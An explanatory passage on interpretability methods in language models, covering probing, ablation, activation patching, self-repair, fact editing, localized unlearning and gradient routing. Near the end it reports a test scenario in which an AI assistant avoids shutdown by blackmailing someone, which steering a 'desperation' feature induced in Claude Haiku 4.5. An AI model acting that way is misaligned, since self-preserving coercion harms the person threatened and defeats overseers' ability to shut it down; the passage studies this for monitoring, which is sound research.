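In the simplest case, the weights of a linear probe define one direction, w, in the space of activations. With w scaled to length 1, the researcher removes whatever part of an activation h lies along it:

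h′ = h − (w · h) w

For example, if w is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (5, 0), then w · h is 3 and h′ is (3.2, −2.4). The probe's weighted sum is now zero for every input. But another probe may find the same information in a different direction, so the researcher trains a new probe, removes its direction too, and repeats this until linear probes no longer work. The researcher then runs the altered activations through the rest of the network. Removing many directions could cause damage whatever they encode, so the researcher should also remove the same number of random directions for comparison.

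*Amnesic Probing* erased properties such as part of speech from BERT's representations and measured how well the model still predicted missing words. A high probe score did not mean that BERT used the property for its predictions. How easily a probe can read a property is therefore not a good measure of its importance to the model.

### The reliability of causal probing

Amnesic probing is a kind of causal probing, in which researchers use a probe to change a representation and then observe the effect on the model's behaviour. An unaffected output proves little if the change left some of the information behind, since the model may still be using it. If the output does change, the cause may be that the intervention also altered other information. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a trade-off between these problems, since a more powerful intervention can change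 the target more completely but may also alter more of the other information.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both problems in BERT. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT has to predict "lock" or "locks". The verb should agree with the singular "boy", even though the plural "keys" is closer to it. They altered BERT's representation of the subject's number and used separate probes to check the result. Completeness measures how fully the subject's number changed as intended, and selectivity (a third meaning of the word) measures how little the representation of the other noun's number changed. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

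| Method, in BERT's last layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP: erases number by repeatedly removing directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| AlterRep: switches number, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: switches number, using the gradients of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

INLP is the repeated erasure described above. AlterRep uses the same probes but pushes each activation to the other side of their boundaries, from singular to plural or the reverse. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasing number works badly because no English sentence corresponds to the result. "Boy" can become "boys", but the noun has no form without number. The altered activations may therefore be unlike any that the checking probes were trained on.

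This weakens the negative results of amnesic probing. If erasing a property has little effect on the output, the network may not use the property, or the erasure may have been incomplete. Switching a property gives a sharper prediction, because a network that uses it should make a specific mistake. BERT normally chose the right form of the verb 98.6% of the time. After AlterRep switched the subject's number, BERT was wrong almost every time at most settings. This is good evidence that BERT's prediction depends on that representation in the last layer, but it doesn't show how BERT worked out that the verb should agree with "boy" and not "keys".

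Such a result is also easiest to get in the last layer, because BERT's prediction comes directly from it. AlterRep was the most reliable method only in the last three of BERT's 12 layers. In the first nine, methods based on nonlinear probes did better, which suggests that BERT may represent number less linearly there. A researcher who erased only what a linear probe could read from a middle layer might leave behind information about number that the network can still use.

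Canby and colleagues' checks have a similar weakness because they are probes too. In the last layer, their checking probe identified the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy on unaltered activations, but nobody can be sure it classifies altered ones correctly. It could also miss information that later layers can still use. So the change in BERT's choice of verb is more convincing than a completeness score of 1.00.

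## Reading an ablation result

Amnesic probing erases one property from an activation and is meant to leave the rest intact. An ordinary ablation is cruder because it overwrites the entire output of one part of the network. If the network then fails at a task, the failure doesn't show what that part was doing.

### Replacing a part's output

The later parts of a network still receive a number from an ablated part, so the researcher has to choose what that number is. Suppose a part outputs 7 on the prompt being studied and between 4 and 8 on other text, with an average of 6. Zero ablation replaces the 7 with 0, and mean ablation replaces it with 6. Resample ablation replaces it with the part's output on another prompt picked at random, which might be 5.

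These methods can give different answers. If later parts work properly only when they receive at least 4, zero ablation will break them, even if the task doesn't depend on whether they receive 5 or 7. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that when a model fails after a zero ablation, the part may have been important, or zero may have been an abnormal input for the parts that follow. They consider averages less harmful, but an average can be abnormal too. If a part outputs 0 half the time and 10 the other half, its average is 5, which it never outputs. Resampling uses only values that the part really produces, but the result depends on which prompt the value comes from, so researchers average the results over several prompts.

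Activation patching also copies in an activation from another prompt, but the researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one respect. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) copy one part's activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris", that part's activation was enough to restore the answer. An ablation instead tests whether the model can still produce the answer without that part.

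### How the method can change the answer

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues reported that the language model GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in the MLPs of its early-middle layers, which encouraged attempts to edit facts there. They had added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name rather than swapping it for another name, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. Zhang and Nanda tried both methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts. Adding noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak almost disappeared when they swapped the names. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, swapping produced the sharper peak.

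The number of layers restored at once also affected the result. Meng and colleagues had restored several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. Restoring them together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high, depending on how many layers they included. The layers may do something jointly that none of them does alone, so the peak describes a group of layers and not layer 16 in particular.

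Another experiment used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier researchers had described a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small that completes such sentences, including three "name movers" that copy the right name into the answer. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either by swapping in another name or by adding noise, and looked for heads with unusually large effects on the probability of "Mary". They found one name mover by swapping and none with noise. They also found a head that detects repeated names, but only with noise. When they corrupted the first two names instead, they found all three name movers with almost every method.

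The method of scoring the answer also affected the results. Two heads in this circuit lower the model's score for the correct name. After the swap, the model gave "Mary" a probability of only 3%, so restoring one of these heads could lower it by at most 3 percentage points, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of them with their threshold. They found both with the logit difference, which compares the model's raw scores (logits) for "Mary" and "John" before it converts them into probabilities. Unlike probabilities, these scores can fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping names where possible, using logit differences, and trying single layers before groups.

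These choices affect which parts look important. The next difficulty would remain even if everyone agreed on the method.

### The radio and the microprocessor

In 1961 the psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that removing any of several resistors from a radio may make it howl, but that this doesn't mean the resistor's function is to suppress howling. The howl comes from the remaining circuit, which now works differently, so explaining it requires knowing how the circuit works. Gregory was criticizing physiologists who had used similar evidence to propose "suppressor regions" in the brain.

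Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the experiment on a larger scale. They studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Other engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring as a working simulation with 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They lesioned one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

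| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games failed | 1,560 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| No game failed | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors that were each needed by only one game form simple circuits, such as adders, which all kinds of programs use. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needed while starting up might be essential to a fourth game, or to a later stage of Pitfall, so it would be a mistake to conclude from these results that the transistors are specialized for a single game.

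Jonas and Kording also tried other standard methods from neuroscience:

- **Wiring.** An algorithm that sorts cells by their connections found several types of transistor, although the chip has only one physical type.
- **Tuning.** A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel. None of the five examples they present had a direct role in setting brightness.
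- **Rhythms.** Average activity in different areas of the chip resembled brain waves. The rhythms were by-products of the computation.
- **Prediction between regions.** They tested whether past activity in one area helped predict later activity in another. This revealed some real connections and missed others.
- **Summary patterns.** They reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which closely tracked the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. These signals are real and important, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip processes instructions.

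Jonas told Science News, in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, that the chip's attraction was that scientists already understand it at every level, unlike anything in biology. They can therefore check whether a method gives the right answer.

Jonas and Kording concede that brains differ from microprocessors in that they evolved, have many kinds of cells and are more redundant, but they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain, which is more complicated. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that engineers could describe the chip's modules one by one and assemble them into a hierarchy, but nobody knows whether a brain has modules that fit together in this way.

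The experiment also made lesions look less informative than they can be, because starting a video game uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Interpretability researchers can often choose simple tasks, as with the sentences about John and Mary. A simple task makes an ablation easier to interpret, but the rest of the system can still react to the damage.

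### Redundancy and self-repair

In the mouse experiments described earlier, Nuo Li and colleagues (2016) found that either half of a motor area could restore the other's activity. If they had silenced only one half and looked only at the movement, they might have concluded that that half was unnecessary.

Language models also compensate for damage, even though their weights don't change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. Its direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the model's chosen answer, with all other outputs held fixed. Its total effect is how much ablating it changes that score when later layers can respond.

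For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should usually be at least as large, since an ablation might also break later layers that depend on the missing output. In one example, after McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before. In the middle of the network, such responses restored about 70% of the lost score, so ablating a layer that directly added 10 points might lower the score by only 3.

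This model was trained without dropout, which researchers had suspected of causing the backup heads they had seen before. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues speculate that parts may sometimes break by accident during training, which would favour networks that keep working when a part fails.

Some late MLPs normally lower the score of the model's top answer. When an attention layer was ablated and no longer raised that score, these MLPs lowered it less, so part of the compensation occurred without another component taking over the layer's role.

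Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after ablating single attention heads, on ordinary text as well as factual prompts. They define it as:

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is the difference, 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without a head that had been helping. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect hardly predicted what an ablation would do, so a researcher can't simply apply a standard correction for self-repair.

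Perhaps 30% of the recovery after ablation came from a step that researchers often ignore. Before computing its final scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Ablating a head often shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, of which one head contributes 0.5. Without the head, the score would be 9.5 if the divisor stayed the same. If the smaller divisor raises all scores by 2%, the score falls to 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other part of the model has taken over the head's job.

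The choice of ablation matters here too. Rushing and Nanda found that, on the tokens where one head in a small model had its largest direct effect, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's score even when the head had been promoting that token.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that layers also oppose one another in undamaged models. It compared the directions of what pairs of layers add to the residual stream, on a scale from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, while layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other. The pattern was absent early in training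 and grew stronger later.

Patrawala and colleagues also found that a layer adjusts the strength of its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output. If a researcher ablates the earlier layer, the later one therefore has less to correct, and its output changes in a way that could look like a repair. This pattern does not appear in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads that researchers found there.

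### Two paths to the same answer

Three hypothetical networks show what a single ablation can miss. Each outputs 1 if a sentence is a question and 0 otherwise.

- In the redundant network, part A detects a question mark and part B detects an opening word such as "what". Either is enough for an output of 1.
- In the backup network, part A detects a question mark. Part B checks the opening word only if it receives no signal from A.
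- In the bystander network, parts A and B do something unrelated, and another part, C, detects questions.

The researcher gives each network the sentence "What time is it?" and replaces the outputs of the ablated parts with 0.

| Ablated | Redundant | Backup | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating one part at a time suggests that A and B are useless in all three networks. Ablating both shows that they are useless only in the bystander network. The redundant and backup networks still give identical results, but the researcher can distinguish them by recording B, which is active all along in the redundant network but becomes active in the backup network only after the researcher ablates A.

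Restoring parts would also have revealed the redundancy. If the researcher switches off both parts of the redundant network and then restores either one, the output returns to 1. A researcher who only ablates will tend to miss such alternatives. But a researcher who only restores single parts will tend to miss parts that work together. For example, the network that multiplied its inputs in the section on attribution needs both parts, so ablating either one destroys the output, but restoring one while the other is off has no effect.

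Testing every combination quickly requires a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. In practice, researchers need some idea of which parts might replace each other.

### Damage beyond the target

An important part of a network can look useless when it is ablated if other parts can do the same job. An intervention can also make a part look more important than it is, by disturbing other parts that actually perform the task.

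Hu and colleagues describe a study of zebra finches by Timothy Otchy and colleagues (2015), in which temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupted the birds' singing. After permanent damage to the same region, the birds also sang badly at first, but they recovered. The immediate disruption apparently happened because the regions downstream had suddenly lost their usual input. Anyone who had seen only the temporary silencing might have concluded that the region was essential for producing the song.

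Recovery alone could also mean that a different region learned to do the job. This is easier to rule out in a language model, which learns nothing between an ablation and its next output. But the model's later parts can still malfunction when they receive activations unlike any in training.

Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in the experiments with John and Mary. In normal sentences, the name movers directed an average of 58% of their attention to the correct name. When they swapped the names, the heads attended to the new correct name in the same way. When they added noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, with 26% on one and 21% on the other. So the noise disrupted how the name movers work, as well as removing information about which name appeared twice.

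The damage also affected attempts to restore the answer. The outputs of earlier heads determine which name the name movers exclude. Restoring those outputs fully recovered the score for "Mary" after a swap, but not after noise. Another head normally helps by detecting the repeated name, but in the noisy runs it appeared to harm the model's performance.

Swapping names avoids many of these problems because both prompts are ordinary sentences. But a patched run still mixes activations from two prompts, so some combinations may be unusual for the model. Patching only one direction within an activation can produce other misleading results.

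### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists often compare the effects of damage to different brain regions. If damage to region A spoils people's performance on task X but not on task Y, X may just be harder, so that any brain damage would affect it first. That explanation fails if damage to region B spoils Y but not X. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber named this pattern a double dissociation in 1955.

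In a famous example from memory research, the patient H.M. could repeat a short list of digits after brain surgery but could hardly form lasting memories of new events. Around 1970, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described another patient, K.F., who could learn new material but could repeat only very short lists. Together, the two cases are hard to explain if short-term and long-term memory rely on all the same parts of the brain in the same way.

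A double dissociation doesn't show that each task has its own module. If one lesion to the microprocessor stops only Donkey Kong and another stops only Space Invaders, the two games are doubly dissociated, even though they run on the same general-purpose circuits. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut made a similar point with an artificial network that linked written words to their meanings. The network had no separate parts for abstract and concrete words, but damage in one place affected abstract words more, and severe damage in another place affected concrete words more.

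Choosing the cases after seeing the results can also mislead researchers. Lesions vary and test scores are noisy, so among enough patients or ablated heads, a few will show opposite patterns by chance. The evidence is stronger if researchers predict the pattern in advance and find it again with new lesions and new versions of the tasks.

Hanna and colleagues applied a prediction from neuroscience to language models. Brain-imaging research suggests that one network of regions responds to language but not to mathematics, reasoning or thinking about other people's beliefs, though some neuroscientists dispute this. Kyle Mahowald and colleagues proposed a related division between formal skills, which get the form of language right, and functional skills, which let people use language to achieve something. Making verbs agree with their subjects is a formal skill, while reasoning and recalling facts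 are functional. They suggested that language models might improve at functional tasks if the models separated the two kinds of skill as brains do.

Hanna and colleagues looked for such a separation in five language models, using five formal and five functional tasks. For each task, they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of parts and connections that could do the task alone. One formal task might use the prompt "The keys on the cabinet", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". To test a circuit, they replaced the activations outside it with those from a contrasting prompt, "The key on the cabinet". If the circuit was sufficient, the model should still prefer "are".

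They then compared the circuits in two ways. The first was overlap, the share of connections in either circuit that belong to both. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, the overlap is 20 out of 180, or 11%. Formal and functional circuits overlapped little, as predicted. But formal circuits also overlapped little with one another, so the models had no single set of parts for formal language. The low overlap between formal and functional circuits is therefore poor evidence for a division between the two.

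In the second comparison, Hanna and colleagues tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another. Both formal and functional circuits did better on other tasks of their own type than on tasks of the other type. This resembles a double dissociation, except that they kept one circuit and ablated everything else. They concluded that formal tasks may share mechanisms even though the models have no unified region for them.

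Redundancy might help explain why the two comparisons disagree. In the redundant question detector, part A is enough to identify "What time is it?", and so is part B. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit could return either, so two searches could return circuits that share no parts but do the same task.

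## Using a location to edit a model or remove knowledge

Fodor conceded that brain surgeons have a good reason to care where things are in the brain. People have a similar reason when they want to correct an outdated fact in a language model, or remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, without retraining the model from scratch. If a location explained how the model produces an answer, it should also be the right place to make the change.

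### Finding a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the method behind the GPT-2 XL result in the previous section. They call it causal tracing. To trace how a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a researcher runs the model three times:

1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves every activation.
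2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. **Restored run.** The noise stays, but the researcher puts back one clean activation, at one token and one layer, and lets the model continue.

The tracing effect is how much the restored activation raises the probability of "Seattle". Suppose the noise cuts this probability from 90% to 2%, and restoring one activation raises it to 46%. The effect is then 44 percentage points, half the drop that the noise caused.

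Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 points. Restoring the activation at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. MLPs had a much larger effect at this token than attention (6.6 points against 1.6). Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it to the residual stream, and that attention later copies these facts to the end of the prompt.

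If this is right, changing one MLP should change one fact. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the MLP's second grid of weights, W, as a memory that turns keys into values. A key is a pattern of activations that stands for a subject, and a value holds facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It finds the key, k, by averaging the activations inside the MLP at the last token of "Space Needle" over 50 short random openings.
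2. It searches for a value, v, that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes the weights so that the key now produces the new value:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here v − Wk is the new value minus the old one. C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and the update uses it to affect those keys as little as possible.

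In a tiny memory where C makes no difference, W might be (2, 5) and the key for the Space Needle (1, 0), which gives a value of 2. To make the value 7, ROME would change W to (7, 5). The key (0, 1) would still give 5, but a key that overlaps with the Space Needle's, such as (0.6, 0.8), would go from 5.2 to 8.2, so an edit can alter facts about similar subjects.

On a test of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit. Ordinary training on a single layer also reached 99.6% for the exact statement, so ROME's success may be weaker evidence that the traced location was right than it first seemed.

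### Comparing tracing with editing

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared them one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew, then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at various layers. They scored each edit mainly by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved, so an edit that raised the probability from 10% to 91% would score 0.9.

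The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. If tracing showed where to edit, the correlation would be positive. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing methods that work on layers 4 to 9 could change them anyway.

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

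These percentages exaggerate the contrast a little. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and making the model more confident of it. Across all these, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The main result also held for a second model, a second set of facts, other measures of success, and when facts were located by setting activations to zero instead.

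The relationship was clearest when the edit imitated tracing by training the model to give the right answer to the noisy prompt. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact during a run, but they distinguish this from where a change in the weights would best change the answer. Tracing had also been useful for identifying the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit this would be surprising, because rearranging a transformer's layers usually does great damage.

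An edit can succeed at a place that never held the fact it changes. For example, an engineer could make the digit adder answer "no" to 7 and 8 by adding a rule after the answer unit that reverses the answer for that pair. The edit would work every time, even though the adder had never stored an answer for 7 and 8 anywhere.

### Whether a successful edit confirms a location

Many researchers check a location by editing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes as expected. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined a case where this check seemed to work well. Earlier researchers had trained a probe on each of a model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones. They picked the 16 heads with the best probes and steered each one by adding the average difference between its activations for true and false answers. The model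 became more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated the experiment and found that steering random sets of 16 heads worked much worse and often had no noticeable effect.

However, the same activations had determined both which heads to steer and how to steer them. A head with a poor probe would also get a poor steering direction, so the random heads were at a disadvantage. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads this way worked about as well as editing every head, but so did editing many of the random sets. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, 5 were each as effective on their own, and none of the 5 had an accurate probe.

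The chosen heads kept a small advantage when the model rated fixed answers instead of writing its own, so they may have some connection to what the model represents as true. But their effect on what the model writes is no evidence that truthfulness is located there, because trained edits to unrelated heads had the same effect. It would be useful to compare against both the same simple edit applied to randomly chosen heads and the best edit researchers can find elsewhere.

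### Removing knowledge from located weights

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses some knowledge and keeps the rest. Many methods first look for the weights that store the unwanted knowledge and then change only those, in the hope of doing less damage to everything else.

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of finding these weights on two models that had learned facts about fictitious authors. Each method picked a tenth of the vectors that MLPs use to write to the residual stream. In both models, changing a random tenth instead gave a better balance between forgetting and retention.

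The methods might have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues set up a test in which they knew the right ones. They first trained a model on the facts it should keep. Then they taught it the facts it should later forget, changing only a randomly chosen tenth of the vectors. Finally, they ran unlearning on either those vectors or a different tenth. Across four unlearning methods and two models, unlearning at the true location was never significantly better than unlearning at the other. With one method, the overall score for forgetting and retention was 0.619 at the true location and 0.625 at the other.

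These scores describe the model immediately after unlearning. A model may stop giving an answer but still store the knowledge needed to produce it, and further training can then bring the answer back. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that existing methods barely changed the vectors that encoded a concept and mostly suppressed them when the model ran. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to extract.

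In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also planted knowledge in known places, but checked whether it returned after unlearning. They divided the personal details of invented people into six groups and let training on each group change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then tried to make the model forget three of the groups and measured which weights each unlearning method changed. On their scale, 0.5 means a method changed the weights assigned to those groups no more than any others, and 1 means it separated them perfectly from the rest.

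SimNPO, the best method for making the model forget email addresses, scored only 0.515. A simpler method that was given the right weights scored 0.915 and was about as effective at making the model forget them. After further training, the model also leaked the fewest email addresses with the simpler method, but SimNPO prevented leaks of phone numbers and driver's licences just as well.

Boglioni and colleagues' result is compatible with Lee and colleagues', because locations that work equally well for stopping an answer may differ in how well they keep it from returning. But Boglioni and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about location, because SimNPO and the simpler method use different training objectives, whereas Lee and colleagues changed only the location. Both studies also confined the knowledge artificially, and it may be spread much more widely in an ordinary model.

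Other recent work is more favourable to locating the weights. Torkzadehmahani (2025), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, reports that a better way of choosing which weights to change improved the balance between forgetting and accuracy with various unlearning algorithms. The damage from unlearning also depends on how much the unwanted knowledge overlaps with the rest. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and algorithms the same, and found that models that kept the two more separate lost less of what they were supposed to keep.

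### Targeting the stage that looks up a fact

The best evidence that knowing where a model represents knowledge can help researchers remove it comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning*, by Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024). They thought that causal tracing and attribution patching often lead researchers to the wrong stage of the computation because they rank parts of the model by their effect on the output.

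Earlier research had divided fact recall into two stages. When a prompt names an athlete, MLPs in the lookup stage add information, such as the athlete's sport, to the activations at the name. In the extraction stage, later parts of the model move that information to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer. Damaging the extraction stage can stop the model from answering one kind of question, but the information is still in the activations at the name, where other parts of the model might use it.

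To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained probes to identify the sport at each layer and chose the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose sharply. For more varied facts, they first found the parts of the model that directly produced the answer, then the MLPs that fed those parts. They edited only the lookup MLPs in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and compared the results with those from editing a similar number of weights chosen for their effect on the output.

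In one task, Guo and colleagues edited models to change which sport they associated with 16 or 64 athletes. When asked in multiple-choice form, the models were much more likely to give the new sport after lookup edits than after the other edits. Guo and colleagues then retrained the models on the true sports of half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the lost knowledge after edits guided by causal tracing, but about 20% after lookup edits. Probes could still read the true sport from the early layers almost perfectly after some of the output-based edits, and were least accurate after the lookup edits.

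The probe result is less independent than the others, because Guo and colleagues had also used probes to choose where to edit. The advantage also varied by task. For example, most methods did about equally well when changing the sport of every basketball player. The retraining test was informative only for the smaller groups of athletes, because the other facts were either too easy or too hard to recover whichever method had been used.

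To make their edits, Guo and colleagues relied not only on a location but also on the third claim on the ladder, about what the MLPs do, and a rough version of the fourth, that lookup comes before extraction. They did not need to know how an MLP gets from a name to a sport.

### Following a feature's connections

Graham Kemp replied to Fodor that it would be useful to know what the carburettor is connected to. A May 2026 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* makes a similar case for knowing what a feature is connected to. It describes two features that were active when a model read a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to text about green and directly promoted words for green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect.

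The two features affected different later features. The researchers identified these by combining the strength of the connection between each pair of features with statistics on how often the pair is active together. The feature that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other was connected to features for web colour codes. So the researchers asked the model for the code for green, and inhibiting the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

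They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when inhibited. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

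| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were therefore barely better than guessing. Downstream connections helped, but the rankings were still often wrong, and ten groups is a small sample. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

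The researchers also looked at several features related to desperation. In a test scenario, an AI assistant could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, which Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to do. Judging by their connections, one feature seemed to be involved in acting on desperation and the others only in discussing it. Strengthening the first feature made the model resort to blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. A researcher who relied on the label "desperation" could easily have chosen the wrong feature to monitor.

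### Building the location in

Developers can decide in advance where a model will store knowledge of a subject, so that they don't have to search for it later. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Training normally uses gradients to adjust all of a network's weights after each batch of examples. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, depending on the example, so that text about a chosen subject mainly changes one part of the network. The developer can later delete that part.

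In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a version of this method on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could update only the reserved parts. For some other articles, they switched the reserved parts off so that the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

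When trained on biology again, the model needed 350 steps to regain the level of an ordinary model, the same number as a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects. A model that had lost its knowledge of biology through a standard unlearning method needed only 50.

The method also works when some labels are missing. In a smaller experiment, researchers trained a model on English and Spanish stories, including 144 million words or word parts of unlabelled Spanish. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model whose training data included about 1 million words or word parts of Spanish. Once the labelled examples had made the reserved part good at Spanish, the unlabelled Spanish mostly changed that part too.

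These models were small, and training on Wikipedia became about 6% less efficient. Shilov and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text but did not test whether the models could do anything dangerous. They also expect that a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several removable modules and models of up to 5 billion parameters. One model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could switch on only the modules that a customer needed. The results were close to those from separate models trained without the excluded subjects. Producing five versions this way took a fifth of the compute needed to train five separate models.

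With labels on only half the data, switching off a module left the model as good at the excluded subject as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Leaving the labelled text out of training instead left it as good as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. The 60% figure is well above zero partly because general knowledge of language helps with any subject.

A built-in location still needs testing. In Roland and colleagues' main experiment, text on the special subjects also changed the shared part of the network about half the time, so a module might not hold everything the model knew about its subject. They also warn that clean separation may be impossible when a harmful ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, and they don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would preserve the separation. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) similarly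 warns against relying on locations found in a trained model once further training has changed it, though it found that gradient-based methods could pick out some of the parts that would matter later.

Researchers have begun to route unwanted behaviour as well as knowledge. The original work on gradient routing included a toy experiment that used reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) in a five-by-five grid. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied the method to reinforcement learning on language models with up to 8 billion parameters.

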